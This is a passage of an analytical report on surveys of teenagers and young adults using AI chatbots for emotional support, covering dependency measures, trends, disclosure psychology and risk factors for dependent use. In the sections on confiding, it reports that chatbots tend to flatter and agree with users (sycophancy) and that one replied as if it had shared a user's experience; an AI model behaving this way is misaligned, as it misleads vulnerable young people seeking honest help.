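The 2026 census also included three questions about dependency. Zimmermann, in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, highlighted the answers as some of the first data on dependency among the children who use AI most. Among AI users, 20% said it would be very or somewhat hard to go a month without AI, as did 42% of daily users. Of those who use AI for homework, 16% found it difficult to start or finish the work without it. Eleven percent of AI users agreed that they sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people did.

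Common Sense Media counted how many of these three signs each child showed. Among AI users, 29% showed at least one and 4% showed all three. Among daily users, 52% showed at least one. The 29% of AI users is about a quarter of all children.

This is a looser definition of dependency than the Rithm Project's. A child who says a month without AI would be hard may only be thinking of essays, and many adults would say the same about a search engine. The child is also making a prediction, and may never have tried to stop. The Rithm Project asked about a growing urge to use AI and about turning to it before people, so its results aren't comparable with the 29%.

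The question about being understood is the most informative about emotional relationships. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 25% agreed that it understood them better than most people, compared with 3% of other AI users. Confiding in AI may make it seem understanding, or children who already feel misunderstood may be more likely to confide in it.

### Students in distress and companions in 16 countries

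The Jed Foundation, an American nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. The results, published in October 2026, show that 57% used AI when they were sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, but only 12% used it for companionship. Most students who use AI when they feel bad apparently do not see it as a companion.

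NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 90% of the students in the survey had used a chatbot, and that nearly two thirds used one for schoolwork and also either as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The two-thirds figure may be higher than the 57% because it counts only students who had used a chatbot. If the 57% refers to all students, it is equivalent to about 63% of those who had used one.

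The sample is large, but the students came from 21 schools and districts that had enrolled in the foundation's programmes. Schools that sign up for mental health support may have more students who are struggling, or more who are used to talking about their mental health.

"Stressed" and "overwhelmed" can also describe much of ordinary school life. A 17-year-old girl NPR interviewed asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many. A 15-year-old boy kept asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades. Both could answer yes to the survey question, though only the boy was looking for reassurance.

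Other surveys have found that young people are much more likely to use AI for schoolwork than for emotional support. In Pew's survey, 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork and 12% for emotional support. Among AI users in Common Sense Media's survey, the figures were 85% and 37%. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who had no part in the 2026 survey, told NPR that roughly as many young people now seemed to use AI for emotional support or coping as for homework. The two uses are nearly equal only when emotional support is defined broadly enough to include nervousness about exams.

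Students who turned to AI in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and to have a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use contributed to these problems or students in distress were more likely to turn to AI. The wording of the question also creates some association with loneliness and anxiety, since a student who never feels lonely or stressed has no occasion to use AI when feeling that way.

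The Gallup survey of November 2026 was much larger and covered more countries. According to Gault, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. They found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. (The lab also published a separate survey in May, Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), which covered nearly 3,000 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France.)

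Gault first says that 33% "had an AI companion" and later says that 33% used AI as one. The second claim is weaker, because someone can use ChatGPT for company one evening without having a lasting AI companion.

If the 93% and the 33% are both shares of the whole sample, they must overlap considerably. Only 7% lacked a strong friendship in person, so even if all of them used AI as a companion, another 26% of the sample had such a friendship and used AI this way too. That means at least three quarters of those who used AI as a companion had a close friend they saw in person. AI companions are therefore not mainly for the friendless, though people with friends may confide in those friends less than they used to. Those who used AI for companionship reported more loneliness, but the researchers said they could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

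An average across 16 countries is also a poor guide to American teenagers. In the United States, Canada and Britain, 20% of young people used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. Ratings of the relationships varied even more. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. It is hard to know how much of that difference comes from the chatbots and how much from national differences in what people consider a good friendship.

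### The figures side by side

Each percentage below is a share of everyone in the sample, apart from some doubt about the Jed Foundation's.

| Survey | People | When | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 in the US, 13–17 | Apr–May 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Same | Any social use of one | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Same | Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
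| Pew Research Center | 1,458 in the US, 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 in the US, 12–21 | Feb–Mar 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13% |
| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 in the US, 12–21 | Nov 2025 | Nearly the same | 19% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 in the US, 9–17 | Mar 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
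| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 US students | Oct 2025–Apr 2026 | Use when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | 57% |
| Gallup, as Gault reports it | Over 16,000 in 16 countries, 15–22 | Published Nov 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

Matching figures can also mislead, because surveys may measure different uses of AI or different groups of people. Robb and Mann's 33% covers conversation practice and flirting among American teenagers, while Gallup's 33% covers companionship among people up to age 22 worldwide. Pew found 12% for emotional support, and the Jed Foundation found 12% for companionship. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* also cites Surgo Health's figure of 12% for people aged 13 to 24 who used generative AI for their mental health.

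All of these surveys rely on what people are willing to admit, and the way some were run may have discouraged honesty. Pew and Common Sense Media both reached children through their parents, who had to agree to the survey and may have been in the room. In the second RAND survey, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. A 14-year-old who hides this from a parent might well hide it on a questionnaire that arrived through the parent's email, so the true figures could be higher.

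The best-supported estimate for American teenagers depends on what is counted. Roughly one in eight say they have used a chatbot for emotional support. Perhaps a third or more have at some time discussed a feeling or a personal problem with AI. Probably around one in ten do so every week, and few would go to a chatbot before a person. Estimates of regular use are the least certain, because they are based on fewer answers and the surveys' results differ. RAND's figures imply that about 8% of people aged 12 to 21 sought advice at least monthly, while Common Sense Media's imply that 20% of children discussed feelings that often.

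### What has changed over time

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample at two different times, and most of these surveys cannot be paired this way. Pew's survey was its first on how often teenagers use AI overall, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Common Sense Media's 2026 census is the first in an annual series, so its first proper comparison will come with the next one.

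Common Sense Media's 2025 and 2026 studies can't be compared to find a trend, because the questions, ages and definitions all changed. Comparing the 72% for "AI companion" use in 2025 with the 32% for discussing feelings in 2026 would suggest a steep fall, while comparing 2025's 12% for emotional support with the same 32% would suggest a steep rise. The available products also changed between the surveys, since Character.AI introduced restrictions on minors in November 2025, according to Robb.

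Even two Common Sense Media surveys from the same year gave different figures. In the census published in June 2026, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot. In October, NPR reported another Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of that age group had used a chatbot or companion. Differences in the questions or samples are a more likely explanation than a decline in use, which almost certainly did not fall that much, if at all.

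The two RAND surveys are the best pair to compare because they covered the same ages and used much the same question, about eight or nine months apart. The share who had ever sought advice rose 6.1 points, from 13.1% to 19.2%. With simple random samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 3.2 points. Weighting might raise that to 4 or 5 points, which is still less than the rise.

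But the two surveys used different panels. For the first, McBain and colleagues used RAND's American Life Panel and a panel run by the polling company Ipsos. For the second, they used RAND's American Youth Panel, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The baseline is also uncertain for the oldest respondents, because it included only 147 people aged 18 to 21. If the true rate for that age group was five percentage points higher than the survey found, the overall rate for early 2025 would rise by nearly two points.

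The survey's wording also seems to have changed. TechTarget's *More kids use AI chatbots for mental health. What's the doc's role?* describes the second survey as covering people who felt sad, angry, nervous or *stressed*. Stress is common and often mild, so adding it could bring in many people who had asked for help once or twice before an exam.

The figures for regular use fit that explanation. In the first survey, 65.5% of those who had sought advice did so at least monthly, which is 8.6% of all respondents. In the second, it was 42.8%, or 8.2% of all respondents. The share of respondents who had ever asked AI for this kind of help grew by almost half, while the share who did so at least monthly stayed about the same.

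If the growth is real, it came mostly from people who had tried it without making it a habit. "Ever" figures tend to rise this way, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice in March and never does so again should still say yes in November. The total can therefore keep rising even when nobody is using AI more. The monthly figure can fall as well as rise, so it is a better measure of whether young people are coming to rely on AI.

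Use of AI in general has probably risen more clearly. A 2024 Common Sense Media study found that seven in ten teenagers aged 13 to 18 had used at least one generative AI tool. In the 2026 census, about nine in ten of those aged 13 to 17 used AI of some kind. Common Sense Media warns that figures from its different studies are not strictly comparable, and the newer figure includes unrequested search summaries. Still, more teenagers now have access to a chatbot when something goes wrong. The RAND surveys suggest that more of them have tried confiding in one, but do not show a rise in the number who do so regularly.

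## Why confiding in a chatbot can feel safer than confiding in a person

Going by the Gallup figures, most young people who use AI for company also have a close friend, so for many of them the reason can't be a lack of people. AccuTrain's headline suggests they may instead believe that opening up to AI is less risky. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied the risks of self-disclosure, which means telling someone private facts or feelings about oneself. *A Disclosure Decision Model* (2000), by the psychologist Julia Omarzu, describes self-disclosure as a choice that weighs possible benefits, such as relief, advice or closeness, against the risks. In her model, people reveal less intimate things when the risk seems greater.

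A chatbot can seem the better choice even when a friend would be the better listener, because the friend might repeat the secret. Suppose a student values a good talk with a friend at 10 points and the same talk with a chatbot at 4, and would lose 100 points if the friend repeated the secret. If the student puts the chance of that at one in ten, the expected loss is 10 points, which leaves the friend at 0 and makes the chatbot the better choice. If the student puts the chance at one in fifty, the expected loss is only 2 points, which leaves the friend ahead at 8. The choice changes with the student's estimate of the risk, even though the friend is equally trustworthy in both cases.

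### What telling a friend can cost

A person may think less of someone who confides in them. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on conversations with 30 people aged 14 to 22, including a teenage girl who asked a chatbot questions about her body because she felt no judgement there. The wish to avoid judgement isn't limited to adolescents. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* describes it among 4,600 survey participants, and those aged 25 to 44 were among the most likely to use AI for emotional support.

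A chatbot won't think less of a user for what they confide, and it usually answers kindly. Will Liem, a researcher who runs an advisory council of 20 to 30 LGBTQ+ teenagers, told Groos about a bisexual Muslim boy who wanted to know how he could be both. The boy expected a backlash in his own community, so he asked on Reddit, where people were harsh. ChatGPT gave him much the same answers in a gentler tone, and he found them easier to accept.

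A chatbot's answers can still reflect assumptions about the user. When Groos asked ChatGPT to help her list her strengths for job interviews, it listed soft, over-feminine ones that she doesn't lead with. She noticed because she studies responsible AI, and she worries that a confused 14-year-old wouldn't notice.

People also tend to overestimate this risk. In experiments for *Let It Go* (2024), Kardas, Kumar and Epley found that people expected to be judged more harshly for revealing something negative about themselves than they actually were. In the calculation above, that is like putting the risk at one in ten when it is really one in fifty. The experiments involved adults, though, and a school may be less forgiving.

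A friend can also pass on a secret. The girl who told Lee that nobody dances at prom any more feared that "the entire school" would see a clumsy dancer, according to The 74. Her reasoning also applies to confidences, since a friend can screenshot a message as easily as a classmate can film a dance.

Confiding in a chatbot can feel safer because it won't repeat a secret to classmates. One young woman in Hopelab's interviews said she felt comfortable telling it "literally anything" because it was not a person who could use her business against her. Another participant, who described severe trust issues, liked being able to delete the log. Both were concerned about what other people might find out, but whether the conversations are private depends on the company that runs the chatbot and on who else has access to the phone. Some young people also keep their chatbot use secret. LGBTQ+ respondents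 in the Rithm survey were more likely than others to hide their AI use.

Confiding in a person can also burden them, which the Rithm researchers link to dependent use. One of Hopelab's participants had been telling a friend about trouble with a partner until the friend went through a breakup and couldn't bear to hear about other people's conflicts. The participant switched to a chatbot "out of respect". That decision is hard to fault, since the friend had set a limit and the chatbot made it easier to keep to it.

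In other cases nobody has set a limit, and the person only assumes there is one. One young woman told Hopelab that you obviously don't want to "trauma dump" on your friends. If she confides in a chatbot instead, her friends don't have to listen, but she never finds out whether they would have been glad to help. Hopelab cites research suggesting that talking problems through with friends, even sad ones, does more good than harm.

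Confiding in someone about a quarrel carries a further risk, because the listener usually knows both people. One young person in the Rithm study had fought with her best friend and told nobody, because she didn't want others to take sides. If she had complained to a mutual friend and then made up with her best friend, the mutual friend would still have remembered the complaint. A chatbot isn't part of the friend group, so the complaint doesn't spread within it.

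The chatbot has no stake in the quarrel, but that doesn't make its answer fair. It gets only her account, and chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. It may well side with her, as the mutual friend might have, but the best friend won't find out.

Finally, confiding in a friend creates an obligation to listen in return, and confiding in a chatbot doesn't. Someone who has had an hour of a friend's attention on Tuesday can hardly be too busy when that friend calls in tears on Thursday. But a person who has listened to a friend can also expect help later, including help that software can't give, such as a lift to the hospital. Freeland Fisher told The 74 that people build reciprocity by burdening one another, and that we should worry about young people who skip this step.

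### The moments that send people to a chatbot

Lee said that she heard "story after story after story" about a single moment when a young person needed to talk about a problem, such as a fight with a best friend or not being invited to Homecoming. Confiding in a person is riskiest at such moments. Telling a classmate about Homecoming means admitting the rejection to someone who may have been invited.

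The 74 reported that virtually every survey respondent described such a crisis. If that claim didn't come from the interviews, it may have come from the roughly 1,500 written answers that Lee's team coded, which would cover at most 63% of the sample. The survey question asked what people had asked AI, and most would answer by describing a particular occasion, so a high share of crises would be partly due to the question. Neither The 74 nor Lee gives a percentage. The safest reading is that crises were very common in the stories young people told the researchers, which doesn't establish how common they are among young people who use AI.

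The crisis stories also seem to conflict with Rajesh's account, in which people drift from getting help with essays to talking about breakups without noticing. Both could be true of the same person. Someone who already uses ChatGPT every evening for homework will probably think of it sooner after a fight.

### How confidences build closeness

The risks of confiding are part of how friendships form. *Social Penetration* (1973), by the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor, argues that people become close by revealing themselves in stages. They start with safe subjects such as music or school and move on to more private ones, each watching how the other handles a small confidence before offering a larger one.

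*Self-Disclosure and Liking* (Collins and Miller, 1994), a review of earlier research, found three connected effects: people like those who confide in them, confide more in those they already like, and come to like someone more because they have confided in that person. The last effect only requires the other party to listen, so it may help explain how somebody grows fond of a chatbot. The first can't occur with a chatbot, because a chatbot has no private life to confide.

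The best-known experiment is by Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997), in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*. They paired students who didn't know each other and gave each pair 45 minutes and 36 questions for both partners to answer. The early questions were mild, and the later ones included when the person had last cried in front of someone. Other pairs spent the same time on small talk. Afterwards the students rated how close they felt to their partners on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.06 for those who had exchanged confidences and 3.25 for those who had made small talk.

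That result doesn't separate the effect of confiding from the effect of taking turns. Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013) separated the two in *Taking Turns*. Some pairs of strangers took turns asking and answering questions. In the other pairs, one person asked all the questions and the other answered, and they swapped roles later. The pairs who took turns liked each other more and felt closer after the first round. They still did after the other pairs had swapped roles, when everyone had both asked and answered.

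Confiding in a chatbot resembles the first half of the slower condition, but the two sides never swap roles. Some chatbots do imitate the missing second half. A young man told Hopelab that he preferred ChatGPT to therapy partly because it replied as if it had been through the same thing. It had not, and he seemed partly aware of this, adding that it "knows what you want to hear".

The risk itself may also matter. Telling a friend a secret shows trust because the friend could betray it, and when the friend doesn't, both of them learn something. If betrayal is impossible, keeping the secret proves nothing. This argument comes from the theory, and none of these experiments tested it directly. If it is right, a chatbot can't remove the risk of confiding and keep everything that confiding does for a friendship. It can still provide relief or advice, which may be all somebody wants on a bad night.

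### Whether people tell a computer more

Researchers have compared what people reveal to computers and to humans since the 1960s, mostly to find out how to get honest answers on questionnaires. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 such studies and found that people revealed more on a computer. The difference was larger when the comparison was with a face-to-face interview and when the questions were sensitive.

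One of the clearest results comes from an experiment within a national survey of American boys aged 15 to 19, which Turner, Ku and colleagues reported in *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence* (1998). They randomly assigned 1,690 boys to answer either on paper or on a computer that read the questions aloud through headphones. Sexual contact with another male was reported by 1.5% of the boys who answered on paper and 5.5% of those who used the computer. Neither group had to say anything to an interviewer, so knowing that an adult would later collect the paper seems to have been enough to discourage some boys from reporting it.

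Unlike a questionnaire, a chatbot replies. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) studied a closer case in *It's Only a Computer*, in which 239 adults talked about their lives with an animated woman who interviewed them on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer was running her and others that a person was controlling her. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing and made less effort to give a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Both groups saw the same animated woman, so the belief that a person was controlling her made people more guarded.

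In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (2018), Ho, Hancock and Miner used a similar deception. Their 98 participants talked online about either feelings or facts with a partner they believed was a chatbot or a person, but who was always a person. Talking about feelings helped participants more than talking about facts, and it helped as much when they thought their partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. So believing that no person is there can make people less guarded, and it didn't reduce the benefit of a single conversation.

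These experiments support the idea behind AccuTrain's headline, but they leave a large gap because the human in each was a stranger, either a researcher or an unseen operator. A teenager choosing between ChatGPT and a best friend faces a different decision. The friend can do more damage than a stranger because she knows everyone involved, but she can also do far more good. Today's chatbots are also much more fluent than the computer systems used in the 1998 and 2014 experiments. If a chatbot comes to seem like a person, some of the fear of being judged could return.

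### What surveys find

In the Knight-Ipsos survey, 48% of high-school-age chatbot users felt freer with chatbots than with the people in their lives. Werdmuller notes that this was especially true of young people from low-income backgrounds. Knight Foundation's *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026) reports that young people feel freest at home and, increasingly, with chatbots, and least free in classrooms and workplaces.

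The research was about free speech, so respondents may have been thinking of opinions as much as personal troubles. Knight Foundation's companion survey, *The Future of the First Amendment* (2026), covered 1,051 adults aged 18 to 29. Their main reason for holding back an opinion was to keep it private. About one in four feared consequences such as being "canceled" around classmates, professors or colleagues, though nearly two thirds had never suffered any for expressing their views. The fear may be exaggerated, or people may be avoiding consequences by keeping quiet.

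A European survey appears to point the other way. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, and the insurer Groupe VYV commissioned the polling company Ipsos BVA to question 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026. Barbier and Marchandon, who covered the results for Reuters, give the share who found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with each of these:

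| Listener | Found it easy |
|---|---|
| Friends | 68% |
| Parents | 61% |
| A chatbot | 51% |
| Healthcare professionals | 49% |
| Psychologists | 37% |

Friends and parents come out well ahead, which seems to contradict the Knight-Ipsos figure. But the CNIL survey rated each listener separately, while Knight-Ipsos asked for a comparison. Someone can find two listeners easy to talk to and one of them easier. Suppose that 100 young people answer both questions:

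| Finds it easy to talk to | People | Of whom freer with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both friends and a chatbot | 40 | 25 |
| Only a chatbot | 11 | 11 |
| Only friends | 28 | 0 |
| Neither | 21 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 48 |

In this invented group, 68 people find friends easy to talk to, 51 find a chatbot easy to talk to, and 48 still feel freer with the chatbot. The real surveys had different respondents, so they can't show how the answers overlap, but the percentages are compatible.

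The comparison in the Knight-Ipsos question was also with "the people in their lives", which includes teachers, classmates and relatives as well as best friends. A girl who tells her best friend everything might still reasonably say that she speaks more freely to ChatGPT than to people in general. The CNIL survey treated friends as a separate category.

The samples differ too. The 48% figure excludes high school students who don't use chatbots, who would presumably be less likely to choose them. Americans may also be more willing to confide in AI. The Leiden researchers found higher use in the United States and Britain than in countries such as France and the Netherlands, and one of them, Flor Miriam Plaza del Arco, said Europeans tend to be more careful about sharing personal information.

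In the lower half of the European table, chatbots scored about the same as healthcare professionals and 14 points higher than psychologists. Seeing a psychologist usually means making an appointment and talking to a stranger, and for a minor it often means telling a parent first. A chatbot requires none of this. Some respondents must have been guessing, since many 11-year-olds have never met a psychologist, but expecting the conversation to be hard is enough to keep someone away.

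Both surveys measured how talking feels, which is only part of deciding whom to confide in. On behaviour, Hopelab cites Rithm's finding that nearly half of those who use AI for emotional support turn to it more often than to people. That is roughly 9% of everyone in the Rithm survey. Gallup's respondents, according to Gault, considered their in-person friendships their strongest, and in most countries the most common rating for an AI companion was medium. AccuTrain's headline therefore fits a large minority of young people if it refers to how free they feel to talk, but a much smaller group if it refers to whom they usually talk to.

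### Reasons that have little to do with risk

Hopelab's researchers sorted what they heard into six reasons for going to a chatbot instead of a person:

- to avoid burdening friends and family;
- to avoid judgement, and keep secrets from being used against them;
- to feel understood;
- to get an answer at once, at any hour;
- to hear from a neutral third party;
- to get concrete advice.

The first two reasons are about risk, and the appeal of a neutral third party is partly about risk too. The others are about getting better or faster help. A young woman wanted help with stress at four in the morning, when everyone she knew was asleep. Another no longer bothered asking people first, because she didn't want to wait two or three days for a reply. A boy whose team had lost its best player to injury before a big soccer match asked his father how to stay calm. He took no risk in asking, but his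 father's answer, to focus on the game, was a poor one. ChatGPT gave him a series of steps, and they helped.

Young people may turn to a chatbot to feel understood even when a close friend is available. A young Black woman talked to ChatGPT about racial slights because her best friend at the time was white and, she felt, wouldn't understand. Another said that her best friend sometimes treated her worries as a joke. Confiding in this friend was also a risk, since she never knew how the friend would react, and she was glad not to have told her everything.

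Hopelab doesn't report how many people gave each reason, and with only 30 participants the counts wouldn't mean much. Nineteen took part in focus groups and 11 in individual interviews, and the researchers chose those 11 because they used AI for support. They also deliberately included a high proportion of LGBTQ+ young people and young people of colour. The study is good evidence that these reasons exist and that some teenagers reject the idea of confiding in a chatbot, as several participants did.

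Neither the risk of confiding in people nor a lack of people to confide in explains one case in Liem's interviews. A girl with close, supportive friends, at a school where at least a third of the students are openly queer, had just started her first relationship with another girl. She sensed some tension and asked her friends how to be a better partner. They all told her she was doing everything right, but she wanted criticism, so she asked ChatGPT.

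Liem calls the problem *relational bias*, meaning that the loyalties or prejudices of the people around someone get in the way of the help that person needs. Examples include a parent who disapproves and friends who approve of everything. He contrasts it with *epistemic bias*, the slant that a chatbot picks up from unrepresentative training data. The girl knew that AI was biased, and used it to get around her friends' bias. The teenagers in his study found a chatbot's bias easier to correct than a friend's preconceptions, because they could reword a question or stop using the tool.

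Others in the same study had nobody available to confide in. When Liem showed his young advisers a finding that teenagers turn to AI because a friend, parent or therapist seems out of reach, one replied that this was less about loving AI than about not having healthcare. All of his participants wished for a person they could trust and feel safe with, and none wished for an app or a tool. The girl with the supportive friends had several such people but lacked one who would tell her what she was doing wrong.

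A chatbot is an odd place to look for a frank opinion. A teenager in Hopelab's study said that AI "agrees with whatever you want to hear", and asked why anyone used to that would talk to somebody who might disagree. Liem doesn't report what ChatGPT told the girl about her relationship, so it's unclear whether the chatbot was franker than her friends or told her she was doing everything right.

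## Who comes to depend on AI for support

Many young people tell a chatbot about a quarrel and then talk to a friend as well, while others come to rely on the chatbot. On the Center for the Developing Adolescent panel, Lee said the best predictor of dependent use was what she calls an inability to be vulnerable: respondents could not be real with the people around them, could not ask for help, or felt like a burden when they did. She and her colleagues had instead expected isolation to explain who became dependent.

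Rajesh told The 74 that loneliness, the number of friends someone has, how busy they are and whether their family is nearby hardly affect who comes to depend on AI for support. If he is right, a popular student with a full calendar can be at more risk than a loner who has one person to call late at night. Parents and teachers could easily miss the popular student because they can't see that the student feels like a burden.

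### What counts as dependence

Lee lists three signs of risky use: turning to AI before people, a growing urge to use it, and emotional attachment to it. Groos adds young people hiding their use from others. Neither says how the team scored the answers. The team may have added them up or analysed each one separately.

How the signs of dependence are scored matters because a young person can show one sign without another. A single score could give the same dependence rating to a girl who is fond of a character she talks to on Sundays but feels no urge to talk to it more, and to a boy who asks ChatGPT first because his friends are asleep but isn't attached to it.

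Lee and Rajesh also rank the predictors without saying how strong they are. The closest they come to an effect size is reporting that Private Processors were more than twice as likely as Social Processors to feel a growing urge, but that compares two types of user rather than people who do and don't feel like a burden.

Feeling like a burden is too common to identify dependent AI users by itself. According to The 74, 57% of low-income respondents and 42% of high-income respondents felt that way, so the overall share is probably around half. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 young people feel like a burden, and that 15% of those 500 use AI dependently, compared with 5% of the rest. Those who feel like a burden would be three times as likely to use AI dependently, but 425 of the 500 would not. A school that treated the feeling as a warning sign of AI dependence would be wrong about most of the students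 it identified, though some of them might need help for other reasons.

The link between having no one to turn to and turning to AI before people is less informative than it sounds, because the two overlap. Someone who has nobody to turn to and uses AI when upset will almost by definition turn to AI first. A link between feeling like a burden and a growing urge to use AI would be more informative, since neither answer implies the other.

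### Why loneliness might seem not to matter

Other surveys, including Common Sense Media's 2026 census and the Gallup survey that Gault covered, find a link with loneliness. Rajesh's claim could still be right, depending on how the team analyzed its data.

Loneliness and feeling like a burden probably go together, and in a statistical model that includes both, whichever is more closely tied to dependent use will account for most of the association. In the invented group of 1,000, suppose that 200 of the 500 people who feel like a burden are lonely, but only 40 of the other 500 are. Suppose also that loneliness makes no difference to the risk of dependent use within either group. Dependent use then affects 32 of the 240 lonely people, or 13%, and 68 of the 760 others, or 9%. Loneliness looks like a risk factor in this comparison, but the difference disappears when the analyst compares people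 with the same feelings about being a burden. Loneliness could still be important, because a lonely year may convince someone that they are a burden.

The non-users create another difficulty. They are the most isolated cluster in the survey, and people who hardly use AI can't depend on it. Leaving them in the analysis can make isolation look harmless, as in this made-up example:

| | Isolated | Well connected |
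|---|---|---|
| Young people | 100 | 100 |
| Rarely or never use AI | 40 | 10 |
| Use AI | 60 | 90 |
| Share of users who are dependent | 30% | 20% |
| Dependent users | 18 | 18 |

Isolation does not predict dependence among all 200, since 18% of each group are dependent. But among those who use AI, the isolated are one and a half times as likely to be dependent. Neither Lee nor Rajesh says whether the team excluded non-users. If it included them, the claim about loneliness could be true of young people in general but mislead anyone worried about a lonely teenager who already uses ChatGPT every night.

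Friendship may be a poor predictor because most people have at least one close friend, as nearly all of Gallup's respondents did. The number of friends varies more, but having more friends adds little support for someone who wouldn't confide in any of them.

### Low-income and LGBTQ+ respondents

Low-income respondents were worse off on every social measure that The 74 reports. Among them, 21% felt lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% of high-income respondents, and 34% felt a strong sense of belonging at school, compared with 62%. Yet The 74 says they are "three times less likely" than others to engage with AI, which could mean that they are a third as likely to use it or three times as likely to avoid it. Either reading suggests that such feelings alone are not enough to produce dependent use.

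Lee's explanation is consistent with this if it applies only to people who have access to AI and know how to use it. It would then also imply that dependent use will grow fastest among poorer teenagers as they gain access, but nobody has tested this.

Groos reports that LGBTQ+ respondents had the lowest rates of nearly every high-risk behaviour, including displacement and emotional reliance. The only exception was that they were more likely to hide their use. But by Lee's account they should be among the most dependent users, because they reported more anxiety than others, felt more like a burden and more often felt that they had no one to turn to.

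LGBTQ+ respondents may have low rates of dependence partly because many of them refuse to use AI. Conscious Abstainers made up 34% of LGBTQ+ respondents and 13.5% of the rest. Groos doesn't say whether the low rates describe all LGBTQ+ respondents or only those who use AI. If they describe everyone, abstention could hide a higher risk among users. For example, if the abstainers are the only non-users, and 24% of LGBTQ+ users and 20% of other users are dependent, then about 16% of all LGBTQ+ respondents would be dependent, compared with 17% of everyone else. Feeling like a burden would then be raising the risk, as Lee says, even though the overall rates don't show it. But if the low rates describe only users, abstention can't explain them, and something else must be protecting these young people.

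In his interview study, Liem argues that queer teenagers learn early to ask who benefits from a system and who gets hurt. His participants initially liked his plan to build an AI tool together, but many turned against it during 2025 as they read about AI's environmental impact, labour exploitation and the ethics of its training data. People who use AI while distrusting it may be slower to rely on it.

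They may also have other sources of support. Most of Liem's participants considered social media one of their most important resources, because they could see people like themselves there. One talked to ChatGPT about asexuality, liked its questions, and then discussed them with a partner and tried out different labels among friends. But these teenagers have spent months discussing AI with a researcher, so they are probably more critical of it than most teenagers.

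The comparison also relies on a small number of people. Conscious Abstainers are about 15% of the whole sample, so LGBTQ+ respondents must have made up roughly 9% of it, or a little over 200 people. That is enough to establish the difference between 34% and 13.5%, but too few to establish a difference of a few points in one of the risky behaviours.

### Surgo Health's "superusers"

Surgo Health's survey allows a partial check on all this, because it covered the same ages at almost the same time. Waters (2026), in *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, an article for the mental health site MindSite News, reports that the company questioned its 1,340 respondents online and by telephone in October and November 2025. It published two reports, which The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) summarises. The first sorts young people who use AI into six segments, listed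 here from the least frequent users to the most frequent:

| Segment | Share of all respondents | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Low-Use Anxious Skeptics | 10% | Distressed and distrustful of AI |
| Thriving Light-Touch Pragmatists | 32% | Have good support and keep AI at arm's length |
| Worried Strivers | 7% | Under pressure and anxious about the future |
| Emotionally Entangled Superusers | 9% | Vulnerable, and turn to AI for connection and coping |
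| High-Hope, High-Use Skill-Builders | 10% | Optimistic, and use AI to learn and create |
| Curious Low-Concern Learners | 10% | Confident, with solid social lives |

Another 21% had never used AI and 1% didn't know what it was. Education Week's count of eight "personas" includes these two groups. Waters describes the Superusers as 9% of young people who use AI, but the shares add up to 100% only if the 9% refers to everyone surveyed. On that reading, the Superusers are about 120 people, or between 11% and 12% of AI users.

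Despite their name, Superusers use AI less often than Skill-Builders and Curious Learners, who seem to be doing well, much like the Rithm survey's Intentional Connectors. Among Black respondents, 18% used AI for emotional support every week, compared with 6% of white respondents. Yet Black AI users were disproportionately Skill-Builders, so people can evidently use AI for emotional support regularly without seeming entangled with it. Hispanic users were more likely to be Superusers.

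Waters also reports that young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely as others to be Superusers. If a quarter of the sample had been bullied, about 20% of them would be Superusers, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Superusers also included many people whose parents put them down or who had experienced violence at home.

The bullying result is better evidence about the direction of cause than Lee's finding about feelings, because relying on a chatbot might make a person feel like a burden but is unlikely to make classmates bully them. A third factor, such as depression, could still contribute to both the bullying and the reliance. Surgo Health describes Superusers as emotionally vulnerable people whose offline support falls short. If it used those traits to define the group, some of the link between being a Superuser and having a hard life comes from the definition.

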